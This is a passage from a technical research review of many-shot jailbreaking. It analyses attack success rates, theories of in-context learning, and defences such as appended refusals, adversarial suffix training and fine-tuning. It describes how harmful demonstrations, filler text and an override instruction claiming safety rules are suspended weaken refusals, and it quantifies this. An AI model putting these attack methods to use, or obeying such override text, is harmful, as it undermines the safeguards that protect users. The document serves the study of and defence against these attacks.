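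The other part is meant to supply that link. Chen and colleagues start with an equation that sets the request's vector after N demonstrations equal to the vector it would have after the model took one gradient step on them. A Taylor expansion then shows that, for a small step, the vector moves in the direction of the average gradient. The expansion is sound, but the starting equation assumes that demonstrations act like a gradient step. The formula also divides by N, so 16 similar demonstrations would move the vector about as far as one. It could explain a drift that grows with N only if the step size grew too.

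The drift measurements alone are equally compatible with averaging or Bayesian updating. A direct test would fine-tune a copy of the model on the demonstrations and compare its internal shift with the one the prompt causes.

### One refusal at the end of the prompt

The same study used the fine-tuning analogy to design a defence called SafeEnd. If harmful demonstrations act as harmful training steps, a safe demonstration should act as a step in the opposite direction. After the attacker's final request, the defender appends one fixed exchange in which a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant refuses. The defence needs no training and no access to the model's weights. The study evaluated the answers with LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier.

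| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

Chen and colleagues list these success rates for 32 harmful demonstrations, but their test of longer prompts gives different undefended rates. In that test, Llama peaks at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations, and Qwen rises from 22.0% with 32 to 39.5% with 256. The undefended rates in the table may therefore belong to other prompt lengths. The defended rates are low in both the table and the longer-prompt test. Between 32 and 256 demonstrations, they stayed at or below about 4% for Llama, Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

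A refusal at the end does not seem to make the model refuse everything. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. Its rate of needless refusals on XSTest, a set of safe requests that look harmful, rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%.

SafeEnd's success is weaker evidence for the theory behind it, because the result depended heavily on where the safe demonstration was placed. Position would matter little if demonstrations acted as training steps whose effects simply add up. On HarmBench, Llama complied with 58.0% of requests when the refusal came at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it came in the middle and 4.2% when it came at the end. A rival defence that inserts ten safety examples into the prompt left the rate at 55.0%.

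The study's formula, which adds a safe shift to the harmful shift at the request itself, also cannot be literally right for models like Llama when the safe text comes after the request. In these models, each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so text placed after a request cannot alter the request's own vectors. It can affect only later positions, including the one from which the model begins its answer.

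Chen and colleagues propose that one refusal can outweigh 256 harmful demonstrations because refusals produce unusually large gradients. They attribute the large gradients to safety training, which maps many kinds of harmful request onto a few standard replies, but they report no measurement of those gradients. A simpler explanation is that the model gives extra weight to the most recent exchange. SafeEnd also cut the success of gradual, multi-turn attacks to zero, which suggests that it works as a general reminder to refuse rather than by specifically reversing many-shot learning. An attacker who knew about the appended exchange could perhaps prepare for it, and Chen and colleagues leave tests against such adaptive attackers to future work.

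### One unrestricted example

Linear attention also lets researchers study attacks and defences mathematically. Anwar and colleagues proved that an attacker who can replace a single example can make a trained linear-attention layer output any number.

The formula for the layer's prediction shows why. With step size c, the prediction is (c/n)·Σyᵢ(xᵢ·x_q), and nothing in it detects or removes outliers. To get a prediction of y_target, the attacker picks an ordinary-looking input x_adv and gives it the label

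y_adv = [(n/c)·y_target − Σyᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)]/(x_adv·x_q),

where the sum covers the other examples. This works unless x_adv·x_q happens to be exactly zero. The attacker can also leave the label alone and choose the input instead.

The false label may have to be very large. With 40 examples of 20 numbers each and a step size of 0.66, moving the prediction by the typical size of a label requires a false label about 14 times that size. Longer prompts require larger false labels, but one example is always enough if label size is unlimited.

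GPT-2-style models were also vulnerable, though in a slightly different way. Changing one input was enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's target, while attacks on labels usually had to change several. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked prompts, helped considerably. Models trained against three altered examples became much more robust against seven. Adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start. Training against input attacks had little effect on accuracy with clean prompts, while training against label attacks had a moderate effect.

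Anwar and colleagues also varied the prompt length, training a separate model for each length. Longer prompts gave more protection when the number of altered examples was fixed, but not when their share was fixed. Neither comparison covers many-shot jailbreaking, because the number of harmful demonstrations grows while their share stays at 100%.

### Many examples with limited changes

A real prompt consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so an attacker cannot write an example of unlimited size. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits how much the attacker can change each example but lets the attacker change many of them.

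Fu and colleagues study how to defend against an attack in which software searches for a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Longer suffixes tend to work better, but searching for them during adversarial training takes more time and memory. They wanted to know whether training on short suffixes could protect against long ones.

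In their mathematical version, the prompt starts with N clean regression examples. A suffix of M further examples follows, and then the new input. The attacker may add a change δᵢ to each input in the suffix, as long as its length ‖δᵢ‖ is no more than ε. In other words, each altered input must stay within a ball of radius ε around the original. The labels stay correct. The attacker tries to make the prediction as wrong as possible, and the developer chooses the layer's weights, θ, to limit the damage:

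min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ½(prediction − true label)²].

Researchers studying image classifiers developed both the ball and this min-max form of training, using small changes to a picture instead of changes to examples. A later section covers that work.

The inner maximum is hard to solve exactly, so Fu and colleagues analysed training on a formula that is always at least as large as the true loss. For this substitute they found the final weights exactly. If the inputs come from a standard bell curve, the trained layer's step size is

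c = 1/[1 + (d + 1)/(N + M_train) + ε²d·M_train²/(N + M_train)²],

where M_train is the suffix length in training. Without an attack the last term vanishes, and c is the ideal step size given earlier. With an attack, the layer protects itself by taking a smaller step, which means it relies less on every example in the prompt.

### Where the square root comes from

Each altered example can shift the prediction by an amount proportional to c/(N + M_test), where M_test is the suffix length in the actual attack. If all M_test examples push in the same direction, they can shift it M_test times as far. When the suffix is short compared with the clean prompt, the squared error therefore grows as c²·M_test².

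Training sets c. Once the attack term dominates the denominator, c shrinks in proportion to 1/M_train², so c² shrinks as 1/M_train⁴. The damage therefore grows as

M_test²/M_train⁴ = (√M_test/M_train)⁴.

If the developer doubles the length of the training suffix, the step size falls to a quarter and the damage from any given attack falls to a sixteenth. The attacker must then use a suffix four times as long to do as much damage as before. The training suffix therefore needs to grow only as √M to protect against an attack suffix of length M.

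The full theorem bounds the error under attack by three terms, of order d, d²/N and N²·M_test²/M_train⁴. It assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the clean prompt and that ε grows as √d, so the attacker can move an input by roughly the input's typical length. The square-root rule also requires a training suffix long enough for the attack term to dominate. With ε = √d, this happens when M_train is well above N/d.

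The formula for c shows the downside of this protection more clearly than the theorem does. The table uses invented values of N = 100, d = 20 and ε² = 20 to show how well the trained layer predicts on a clean prompt of 100 examples.

| Training suffix | Step size c | Average squared error, clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 12.3 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 16.9 |
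| 40 | 0.03 | 18.8 |

A layer that ignored its prompt and always predicted zero would have an error of 20. Training on long suffixes brings the layer close to that baseline, so in this model most of the robustness comes from the layer losing its ability to learn in context.

The bound cannot distinguish a useful layer from one that always predicts zero. With standard normal inputs, the bound is never lower than 2d, whereas always predicting zero gives an error of d/2 on the same measure under any attack of this kind. The theorem therefore describes how fast vulnerability might grow, but it doesn't guarantee good predictions under attack. Real transformers may not have to sacrifice as much accuracy for robustness, since Anwar and colleagues' GPT-2-style models became robust to altered inputs with little loss of accuracy. A single linear layer can only reduce its step size, while a deeper network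 may learn to give suspicious examples less weight.

### Tests on five language models

Fu and colleagues then tested the square-root rule on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests followed by suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens, and mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. A search method called GCG produced the suffixes. They then tested each trained model on 100 harmful requests with suffixes of eight lengths, from 5 to 120 tokens, and used a language model to judge the answers.

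Training on 20-token suffixes cut the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120-token suffixes. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. The models answered ordinary instructions somewhat less well after training, but their answers were still about as good as those of an older OpenAI model, or better.

The success rate of GCG attacks rose with √M_test/M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. The pattern was less consistent for four other suffix attacks that were not used in training. The correlation for GCQ, one of the four, was 0.72 on Qwen and zero on Llama 3. In some cases, training had already brought success rates close to zero, which left little variation to explain.

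These correlations support the practical finding more than the exact formula. Any ratio that rises with the test length and falls with the training length, including M_test/M_train without the square root, would probably correlate with the success rate. To test the exponent, researchers would need to compare several such ratios or check whether pairs of lengths with the same value of √M_test/M_train give the same success rate. The experiments measured only the models' answers, so they do not show that training reduced anything like a step size inside the network.

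### From suffixes to demonstrations

Fu and colleagues cite many-shot jailbreaking as one reason to study long attacks, but they did not test it. If their rule carried over to many-shot jailbreaking, training on a few dozen harmful demonstrations might protect a model against a thousand, though several differences between the two settings make that uncertain.

Their suffixes are token strings that software has optimised against a model, whereas many-shot demonstrations are readable text that needs no optimisation. In the regression version, the attacker alters the inputs and leaves the labels correct, but in many-shot jailbreaking the harm is in the answers, which correspond to the labels. The theorem also assumes a substantial number of clean examples before the suffix, while a many-shot prompt may contain only harmful ones.

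The theorem also differs from the power law that Anil and colleagues measured because it gives only an upper bound on the squared error. The actual error could be far lower and grow more slowly, so a bound that grows as M_test² does not predict any particular slope for their NLL curves.

In the same study, adversarial training on suffixes clearly helped against PAIR, the readable rewording attack mentioned earlier, but longer suffixes brought no steady improvement. PAIR succeeded on 84% of requests to the original Vicuna model, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. On Qwen, its success rate fell from 71% to 20% with 5-token suffixes and was 26% with 50-token ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that suffix attacks and rewording attacks may work through different mechanisms. Developers who want protection against many-shot prompts may have to train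 models on demonstrations, an approach covered later in this reference.

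## Experiments with harmless and repeated text in long prompts

The theories in the last three sections all assume that harmful demonstrations work because of what they contain. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, a 2025 study by Kim, Lee and colleagues, challenges that assumption. The researchers filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, copies of a single exchange and meaningless text, and concluded that a prompt's length matters more than its content. Their detailed results are more mixed. Filler weakened refusals, but they tested it only in prompts that also told the model to ignore its safety rules. On some models, content made a large difference even when prompts were the same length.

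### Models, prompts and scoring

Kim and colleagues ran their main tests on six open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B, 14B and 72B. Each prompt had an opening instruction, then filler text, then a harmful request. They used 50 requests, after dropping any that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o answered when asked directly. They ran each test five times, with the filler text in a different order each time.

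GPT-4o judged the answers, and it was right on 96% of a sample of 500. It had to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, and was told that an acceptance was probably harmful. A garbled answer without a refusal could therefore count as a success. With only 50 requests, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The published error bars are mostly much smaller because they reflect only variation across the five runs on the same requests.

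Kim and colleagues compared three opening instructions. The ordinary instruction asked the model to be a helpful chatbot, the override claimed that the model's safety rules were suspended, and the third instruction forbade the usual phrases of refusal. The researchers used the override in every experiment with harmless, repeated or meaningless text, and tried the ordinary instruction only with harmful demonstrations. Their results therefore show how such filler affects a prompt that already contains a jailbreak, but not whether filler alone would weaken refusals.

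### Harmful demonstrations with an ordinary instruction

With the ordinary instruction and 256 harmful demonstrations of about 250 tokens each, no model complied with more than 10% of requests. With 512 demonstrations, which nearly filled the context window, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 92% and Llama 3.1 70B with 78%. The rate was 22% for Qwen 14B, 4% for Qwen 72B and zero for the two smaller Llama models.

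The Bayesian formula with equally informative demonstrations predicts such a late jump, even though the jump looks like a breakdown at the edge of the window. For Qwen 7B, the success rate rose from 10% to 92% between 256 and 512 demonstrations, a rise of 4.6 in log-odds. Extrapolating back to 128 demonstrations with the same slope predicts a success rate of 1.1%, and the measured rate was 1.6%. The power-law formula for one-word answers would need an exponent of nearly 5 to produce the same jump. Three points are weak evidence for any curve, but they show that a sudden rise is compatible with steady learning.

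Llama 3.1 8B never complied in these tests once the prompt held any demonstrations. In a separate comparison, its NLL fell steadily as demonstrations were added, while the attack success rate stayed close to zero. Kim and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust NLL, which tends to fall as any text gets longer. It could also mean the model was learning from the demonstrations, but not enough to comply.

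### Harmless, repeated and meaningless text

The researchers took the harmless exchanges from a public collection of questions and answers. They used essays by the investor Paul Graham as continuous prose. They used lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as a placeholder, as meaningless text, formatted either as prose or as questions and answers.

The table gives success rates for three of the models with the override instruction. With no filling, the rates were about 2% for Llama 8B, 3% for Llama 70B and 10% for Qwen 7B.

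| Filling | Llama 8B, 8,000 tokens | Llama 8B, 128,000 | Llama 70B, 8,000 | Llama 70B, 128,000 | Qwen 7B, 8,000 | Qwen 7B, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful exchanges | 0% | 0% | 2% | 85% | 4% | 87% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 2% | 0% | 2% | 68% | 8% | 50% |
| Varied harmless exchanges | 6% | 2% | 45% | 33% | 0% | 71% |
| One harmful exchange, repeated | 33% | 0% | 21% | 79% | 14% | 4% |
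| One harmless exchange, repeated | 36% | 1% | 68% | 85% | 6% | 8% |
| Essays | 44% | 0% | 91% | 15% | 2% | 68% |
| Lorem ipsum prose | 21% | 5% | 56% | 95% | 2% | 18% |
| Lorem ipsum questions and answers | 28% | 4% | 47% | 76% | 2% | 10% |

The Llama results are the best evidence that an attack can succeed without harmful demonstrations. At 8,000 tokens, every type of harmless or meaningless text worked better on the Llama models than varied harmful exchanges did. Long prompts were not always necessary, since a single harmless exchange of about 250 tokens raised the attack's success rate on Llama 70B from 3% to 83%. The exchange may have made it look as though the assistant had already accepted the override.

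Longer prompts also did not steadily weaken refusals. Kim and colleagues describe compliance peaking early, often at 500 to 1,000 tokens, then declining, then rebounding near the maximum length. Llama 70B complied with 91% of requests after 8,000 tokens of essays but only 15% after 128,000. One possible reason for the decline is that the override comes at the start of the prompt and loses influence as more text follows it. This would also explain why the early peak was missing with the ordinary instruction, which contains no override.

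Among prompts of equal length, content sometimes greatly affected how often models complied. With the longest prompts, Qwen 7B complied with 87% of requests after varied harmful exchanges but only 4% after copies of one harmful exchange. With its filters off and 512 exchanges in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 31% of requests after varied harmful exchanges, 3% after copies of one harmless exchange and 1% after copies of one harmful exchange.

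The researchers' test of density also only partly supports their claim about length. They built prompts from harmful exchanges of roughly 1,000, 250 or 64 tokens. In the longest prompts, Llama 70B's rates were similar, at 88%, 85% and 80%. But at 8,000 tokens, its rates differed widely, at 6% with eight long exchanges, 2% with 32 medium ones and 68% with 128 short ones.

Safety training complicates the comparison between harmful and harmless text. Before instruction and safety training, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful demonstrations than to harmless ones, as we would expect if it learns from examples in the prompt. After this training, it was more vulnerable to the harmless ones. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so the finished model may have learned to recognise a prompt full of harmful exchanges while remaining vulnerable to other long prompts.

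### What each account predicts

The accounts of in-context learning make different predictions for these fillings. A rival account, that safety behaviour simply degrades in long inputs, makes another.

| Account | Meaningless filler | One harmful demonstration, repeated | Varied harmful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-head averaging | No move toward compliance | Rises as attention leaves the start token, then levels off | Rises toward the limit for the whole pool |
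| Bayesian, independent evidence | No change | Rises as quickly as with varied ones | Rises |
| Bayesian, overlapping evidence | No change | Rises little after the first copies | Rises, with diminishing returns |
| One step of gradient descent | No change | Same effect as a single copy | Rises as the examples cover more kinds of request |
| Degradation with length | Rises | Rises equally | Rises equally |

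In the gradient-descent account, repetition adds nothing because a training step averages over its examples.

The results for Qwen 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly fit the accounts in which repetition adds little. The simple Bayesian formula, which only counts demonstrations, fits them poorly. None of the learning accounts explains Llama 70B's results, because lorem ipsum text contains no exchange to learn from and still led to 95% compliance. These accounts can more easily explain the effect of harmless exchanges, which might teach a model that this assistant answers every question. Kim and colleagues suggest that models pick up such a general tendency to respond.

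The Bayesian account also predicts that harmless demonstrations will weaken an attack if they count as evidence against the harmful task. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports this pattern in seven models that take both images and text, including GPT-5.4. Success rose with the number of harmful demonstrations and with their share of the total. Llama 70B fits the pattern in Kim and colleagues' longest prompts, where the success rate was 85% with harmful exchanges, 68% with the mixture and 33% with harmless ones. For Qwen 7B, however, the mixture had the lowest success rate.

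More demonstrations do not always help the attacker either. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) found no steady gain from adding demonstrations on open models of about 8 billion parameters. They attribute this either to small models' weaker use of long text or to safety training aimed at long attacks.

### The conflict over topics

In the 2024 experiments, demonstrations about discrimination did not make Claude 2.0 answer requests about deception. Kim and colleagues found that mixing topics had no consistent advantage over using a single topic. In their longest prompts, the attack success rate on Llama 70B was 85% with mixed topics, while single topics ranged from 43% for discrimination to 100% for crime. On Qwen 7B, the rate was 87% with mixed topics and ranged from 46% to 96% with single topics.

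They suggest that the source of the demonstrations may explain the difference. Their demonstrations came largely from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had an unrestricted model write new ones. If the attack depends on showing a model harmful text it has not seen before, public examples may work less well regardless of topic.

The override offers a simpler explanation. It already instructs the model to answer everything, which Claude 2.0 may have learned to do from varied demonstrations, so varying the topics can add less. The override also changes the baseline. Qwen 14B complied with 36% of requests with the override and no demonstrations, while Claude 2.0 started near zero.

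Other differences could contribute. Claude 2.0 is an older model, it was tested on prompts of up to about 70,000 tokens, and the classifier checked its responses for harmful content instead of acceptance. Kim and colleagues also did not separate their 50 requests by topic, so some may have matched the demonstrations, and the test does not cleanly isolate topic mismatch. The Claude result, by contrast, is hard to explain by length, because prompts of similar length succeeded or failed depending on their topics.

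### Refusals in long prompts without an attack

If length alone weakens safety behaviour, models should refuse less often when harmless text surrounds a plain harmful request. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this, and the effect varies widely between models.

As a control in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed each of 100 AdvBench requests, word for word, inside harmless text and then asked a neutral question about the whole. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. GPT-5.2 and two Claude 4.5 models stayed at 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then 55%. Length alone had little effect on safety for most of these models, although the scoring was lenient because a response counted as unsafe only if it fully carried out the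 request.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, found that adding random text to a prompt could raise or lower a model's refusal rate. They gave AI agents harmful multi-step tasks and added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed very high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, although the paper gives its final rate as about 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. Grok's performance on harmless tasks had also dropped to zero by 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate did not mean it completed more harmful tasks.

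*LongSafety* by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found larger declines when it paired 1,543 risky instructions with documents averaging 5,424 words. All 16 models gave fewer safe answers with the document than without it. The safety rate fell from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o and from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Part of the drop comes from the scoring. A model needed only one safe answer without a document, but with one it had to answer safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after. If the two answers were independent and the document had no effect, Haiku's rate would still fall to about 81%, which accounts for most of its decline. Llama's would fall only to 55%, far above the 13.4% observed.

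The documents were also about the harmful subject, and for some models this relevance mattered more than length. GPT-4o's safety rate dropped sharply when Lu and colleagues added the 500 most relevant words, then hardly changed as the document grew. The Llama 3.1 models kept becoming less safe as length increased. In a separate comparison, all four models were least safe with relevant text, and about as safe with random words as with unrelated documents.

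### Diluted attention and short safety training

One explanation for degradation is that added text dilutes the attention given to whatever keeps the model safe, because total attention is fixed. Suppose a safety instruction has 100 tokens and each gets 50 times the weight of a filler token. The instruction receives half of the attention when there are 5,000 filler tokens and less than 5% when there are 100,000. A head can counteract this by giving the instruction higher scores as the prompt grows. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that attention to the original input falls as a reasoning model writes more text before answering, but this is only a correlation.

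*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) provides the most direct test. It embedded short unsafe passages in Wikipedia text and ran 15 configurations of guardrails, separate classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the guardrails' detection rate fell from 76% to 25%. When copies of the unsafe passage replaced the Wikipedia text, the rate fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of unsafe text, and a smaller part came from length itself.

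Chen, Wu and Hu also intervened on six guardrails. Removing the surrounding text raised detection from 48% to 70%. Detection rose by 6.4 percentage points when they multiplied attention to the unsafe passage by eight in the few heads that tracked it best. The same change in random heads had almost no effect. Attention therefore contributes to the failure, though increasing it recovered only part of the lost detection.

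This kind of dilution does not carry over easily to many-shot jailbreaking. A prompt full of harmful demonstrations resembles the condition with repeated unsafe passages, where nothing dilutes the signs of harm. The final request also comes right before the model's answer. However, a safety instruction at the start of the prompt could lose influence.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, measured that effect in ordinary use. In one example, a user tells an agent to ask before deleting any email, and much later asks it to resume cleaning the inbox. GPT-5.5 completed such tasks but broke the earlier rule in 1.0% of runs after a short history and 12.4% after a long one. When the new request restated the rule, the rate after a long history was again 1.0%. The model could still follow the rule in a long conversation, but sometimes failed to apply it when it appeared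 only much earlier. Refusals learned in training do not depend on a sentence in the prompt, so this finding may be weak evidence about them.

The other explanation is that safety training used mostly short conversations, so long prompts fall outside what the model learned to handle. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest a similar cause for the general decline in performance they observed. The explanation would fit the large differences between models, since their developers use different training data, but none of these studies tested it by varying the length of the safety training examples.

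Degradation also cannot explain all of the 2024 results. Claude 2.0 began to insult users after a few short exchanges, long before its context window was full. On the yes-or-no personality questions, a model that had become unreliable would give answers closer to chance instead of matching the demonstrated trait.

### An experiment to separate learning from degradation

An experiment could separate the effects of content and length by comparing equally long prompts filled with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, exchanges in which the assistant refuses harmful requests, or unrelated prose. All would use the ordinary instruction and end with the same requests. If models learn from the content, harmful exchanges should raise compliance, refusals should lower it, and prose should leave it unchanged. If length alone is responsible, compliance should rise equally in all four conditions. If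 both matter, the rise with prose would measure the degradation caused by length, and the further rise with harmful exchanges would measure the effect of the demonstrations.

Kim and colleagues tested most of these conditions but did not include refusing demonstrations, and they used the override with every type of text except harmful demonstrations. A new experiment would also need more than 50 requests, because detecting a difference of 10 percentage points near a 50% success rate takes about 400 independent requests per condition. Using the same requests in every condition could reduce that number. Researchers should include models that have not been trained against many-shot attacks, stay well below the maximum context length, and ask harmless questions at the same point in each prompt. If a model also fails the harmless questions, its failure to refuse may be part of a general breakdown.

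## Attempts to train and prompt the vulnerability away

Defences also test these explanations, because each predicts which defences should work. If safety training only lowers the prior probability of complying, more of it should raise the NLL curve for harmful answers without flattening it. A model that had learned to ignore invented exchanges would have a flatter curve. If demonstrations only bring out an ability the model already has, they should fail on a model that has lost that ability.

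### Training on short versions of the attack

Anil and colleagues first tested whether more of the training developers already used would solve the problem. They measured the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ordinary conversations. The NLL intercept rose as training went on, but the exponent did not fall, and the floor K hardly moved. (The probability of a harmful answer decreased, though one caption in the paper mistakenly says the intercept did.) By the formula given earlier, a higher intercept means the attacker needs more demonstrations, but a long enough prompt still works.

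Reinforcement learning can make a model more confident in its preferred answers, which lowers the probability of all others and might raise the intercept for a reason unrelated to safety. To check this, the researchers recomputed Claude 2.0's probabilities at several temperatures. Higher temperatures spread probability more evenly. Even the best temperature lowered the intercept only slightly compared with the rise during training, so overconfidence explains little of that rise.

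They then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with 1 to 10 demonstrations. The demonstrations' questions, their answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which makes eight combinations, but the final answer was always harmless. They fine-tuned on up to about a billion tokens of this mix and tested the model with 1 to 30 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations in the test prompt | Answer measured | Effect of fine-tuning on the curve |
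|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions, harmless answers | Harmless | Slope falls toward zero |
| Harmful questions, harmless answers | Harmless | Slope falls toward zero |
| Harmless questions, harmful answers | Harmful | Intercept rises, slope about the same |
| Harmful questions, harmful answers | Harmful | Intercept rises, slope about the same |

The model produced the results in the first two rows because it had become so likely to answer harmlessly that harmless examples no longer made a difference.

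The last two rows are more surprising. Training made harmful answers less likely at every length but left the demonstrations with about as much influence as before. In the training mix, the final answer is never harmful, whatever the demonstrations show. A model that had fully learned this would stop treating harmful demonstrations as evidence, and its curve would be flat. The result fits the view that safety training changes only the prior. It also suggests that the square-root rule for adversarial suffixes does not apply to demonstrations, since under that rule training on 10 demonstrations should have helped against far more than 30.

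Reinforcement learning gave the same result for harmful demonstrations. The researchers trained a smaller version of Claude 2.0, replacing the usual harmful requests in its training mix with attacks of up to 10 shots. The result was qualitatively the same even when these attacks made up as much as half of the mix.

These experiments measured only NLL, not how often the trained models complied. The filler-text experiments showed that a falling NLL need not mean more compliance, since demonstrations can reveal the tone and format of a long answer even if the model would still refuse. The intercept is also ambiguous. During reinforcement learning, the NLL of harmless answers rose too, probably because the model's wording had drifted from the wording of the test answers, and the same drift could have raised the curve for harmful answers. The unchanged slope is therefore good evidence that the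 demonstrations still influenced the model, but weaker evidence that a longer attack would have succeeded.

### Refusals and warnings added to the prompt

Anil and colleagues also tried two defences that change the prompt but not the model. The first, which Wei, Wang and colleagues had proposed in 2023, places refusals before the incoming text. Anil's team used 20 harmful questions with refusals that Claude 2.0 had written. The second defence places one warning before the attack and another after it. The opening warning says that the coming question may be an attempt to trick the model into acting against its values, or may be harmless. The closing warning reminds the model to reply only if doing so doesn't conflict with its principles.

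With 205 harmful demonstrations and no defence, the attack succeeded on 61% of 256 requests. The refusals reduced this to 54% and the warnings to 2%, which is about the error rate of the classifier that scored the answers. The main text says the requests came from the deception category, but the appendix says they came from all categories. The appendix is probably right, because 61% is closer to the 59% average across the four categories in earlier tests at this length than to the 73% for deception.

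The refusals had a small effect, about what one would expect if each refusal cancelled one harmful demonstration. The attack would then be as strong as one with 185 demonstrations. Claude 2.0's average success rates were 46% at 128 demonstrations and 59% at 205, so interpolation gives roughly 56% at 185, a fall of three points from the rate at 205. The measured fall was seven points, with a margin of error of about six points on each rate. A defender relying on refusals would need to add more of them as attacks got longer, which the researchers call impractical.

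The number of demonstrations alone cannot explain the warnings' effect, since a few sentences of warning counteracted 205 demonstrations. The effect is also evidence against the idea that long prompts destroy a model's ability to refuse, because Claude 2.0 could still refuse after nearly 70,000 tokens when the prompt included the warnings.

The warning at the end probably accounted for most of the effect, though the researchers did not test the two separately. The single refusal that Chen and colleagues append after the final request was highly effective there but nearly useless at the start of the prompt. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) provides related evidence from four short jailbreaks surrounded by padding. Safety instructions in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation, worked well in short contexts but became less effective as the padding grew, and eventually did worse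 than no instructions. Defences that adjusted the model's internal vectors at every token kept working.

Anil and colleagues did not measure how often the warnings made Claude 2.0 refuse harmless requests, leaving that to future work. They also did not test the warnings against attackers who knew about them and wrote demonstrations to counter them.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery reached a more hopeful result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 paper. The two researchers combined fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B with input cleaning, in which the company hosting a model deletes from the user's input the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. An attacker can then only imitate a conversation by using made-up labels inside a single user message.

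The training set had about 4,000 examples. The attack examples contained 8 to 65 demonstrations of insults or 8 to 49 of harmful compliance. Half of these attacks used the real markers and half used random made-up labels. Every attack ended with a refusal or a polite answer, and the model learned only from that final response. The other examples were ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve normal in-context learning.

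The researchers tested the model with up to 48 demonstrations from four sources, two of which they had not used in training. For the longest prompts, two language models judged 100 answers per condition, and the table shows the average of their verdicts.

| Source of the attack | Inappropriate answers before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning, markers removed | After fine-tuning, markers removed |
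|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 45% | 2% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21.5% | 4% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Insults, source used in training | 96.5% | 1.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% |

With markers removed, fine-tuning changed the slopes substantially but shifted the intercepts by at most 0.05 on the plots' logarithmic scale, the opposite of the pattern in the 2024 experiments. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope went from −0.022 to −0.013. On the other three sets it became slightly positive, so added demonstrations made the harmful answer a little less likely.

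Ackerman and Panickssery say the fine-tuned model generalised beyond its training set only when its training included the examples with made-up labels. These examples may have taught the model that a conversation quoted inside a user's message is not a record of its own behaviour. If so, in Bayesian terms, training would have reduced the evidence that each demonstration provides as well as the prior.

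Anil and colleagues also tested on longer prompts than they trained on, with up to 10 demonstrations in training and 30 in testing, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested only within the range of lengths they had trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery's flat curves therefore show that training can protect a model at familiar lengths and on some unfamiliar content, but not that the protection extends to an attack with 500 demonstrations.

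They estimate that the fine-tuned model would begin to comply with the first set of harmful requests at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this out of reach because they give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. But the model, Llama 3.1 8B, accepts up to 128,000 tokens, and the filler-text experiments used prompts of that length, so anyone could test the prediction on it.

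Input cleaning may also protect larger models less well. On Ackerman and Panickssery's small model, it stopped nearly all the attacks with harmful requests even before fine-tuning, but they suspect this was because the model had trouble reading the made-up labels as a conversation. Changing the labels did not weaken the attack on Claude 2.0 and may have strengthened it.

### Effects on ordinary use

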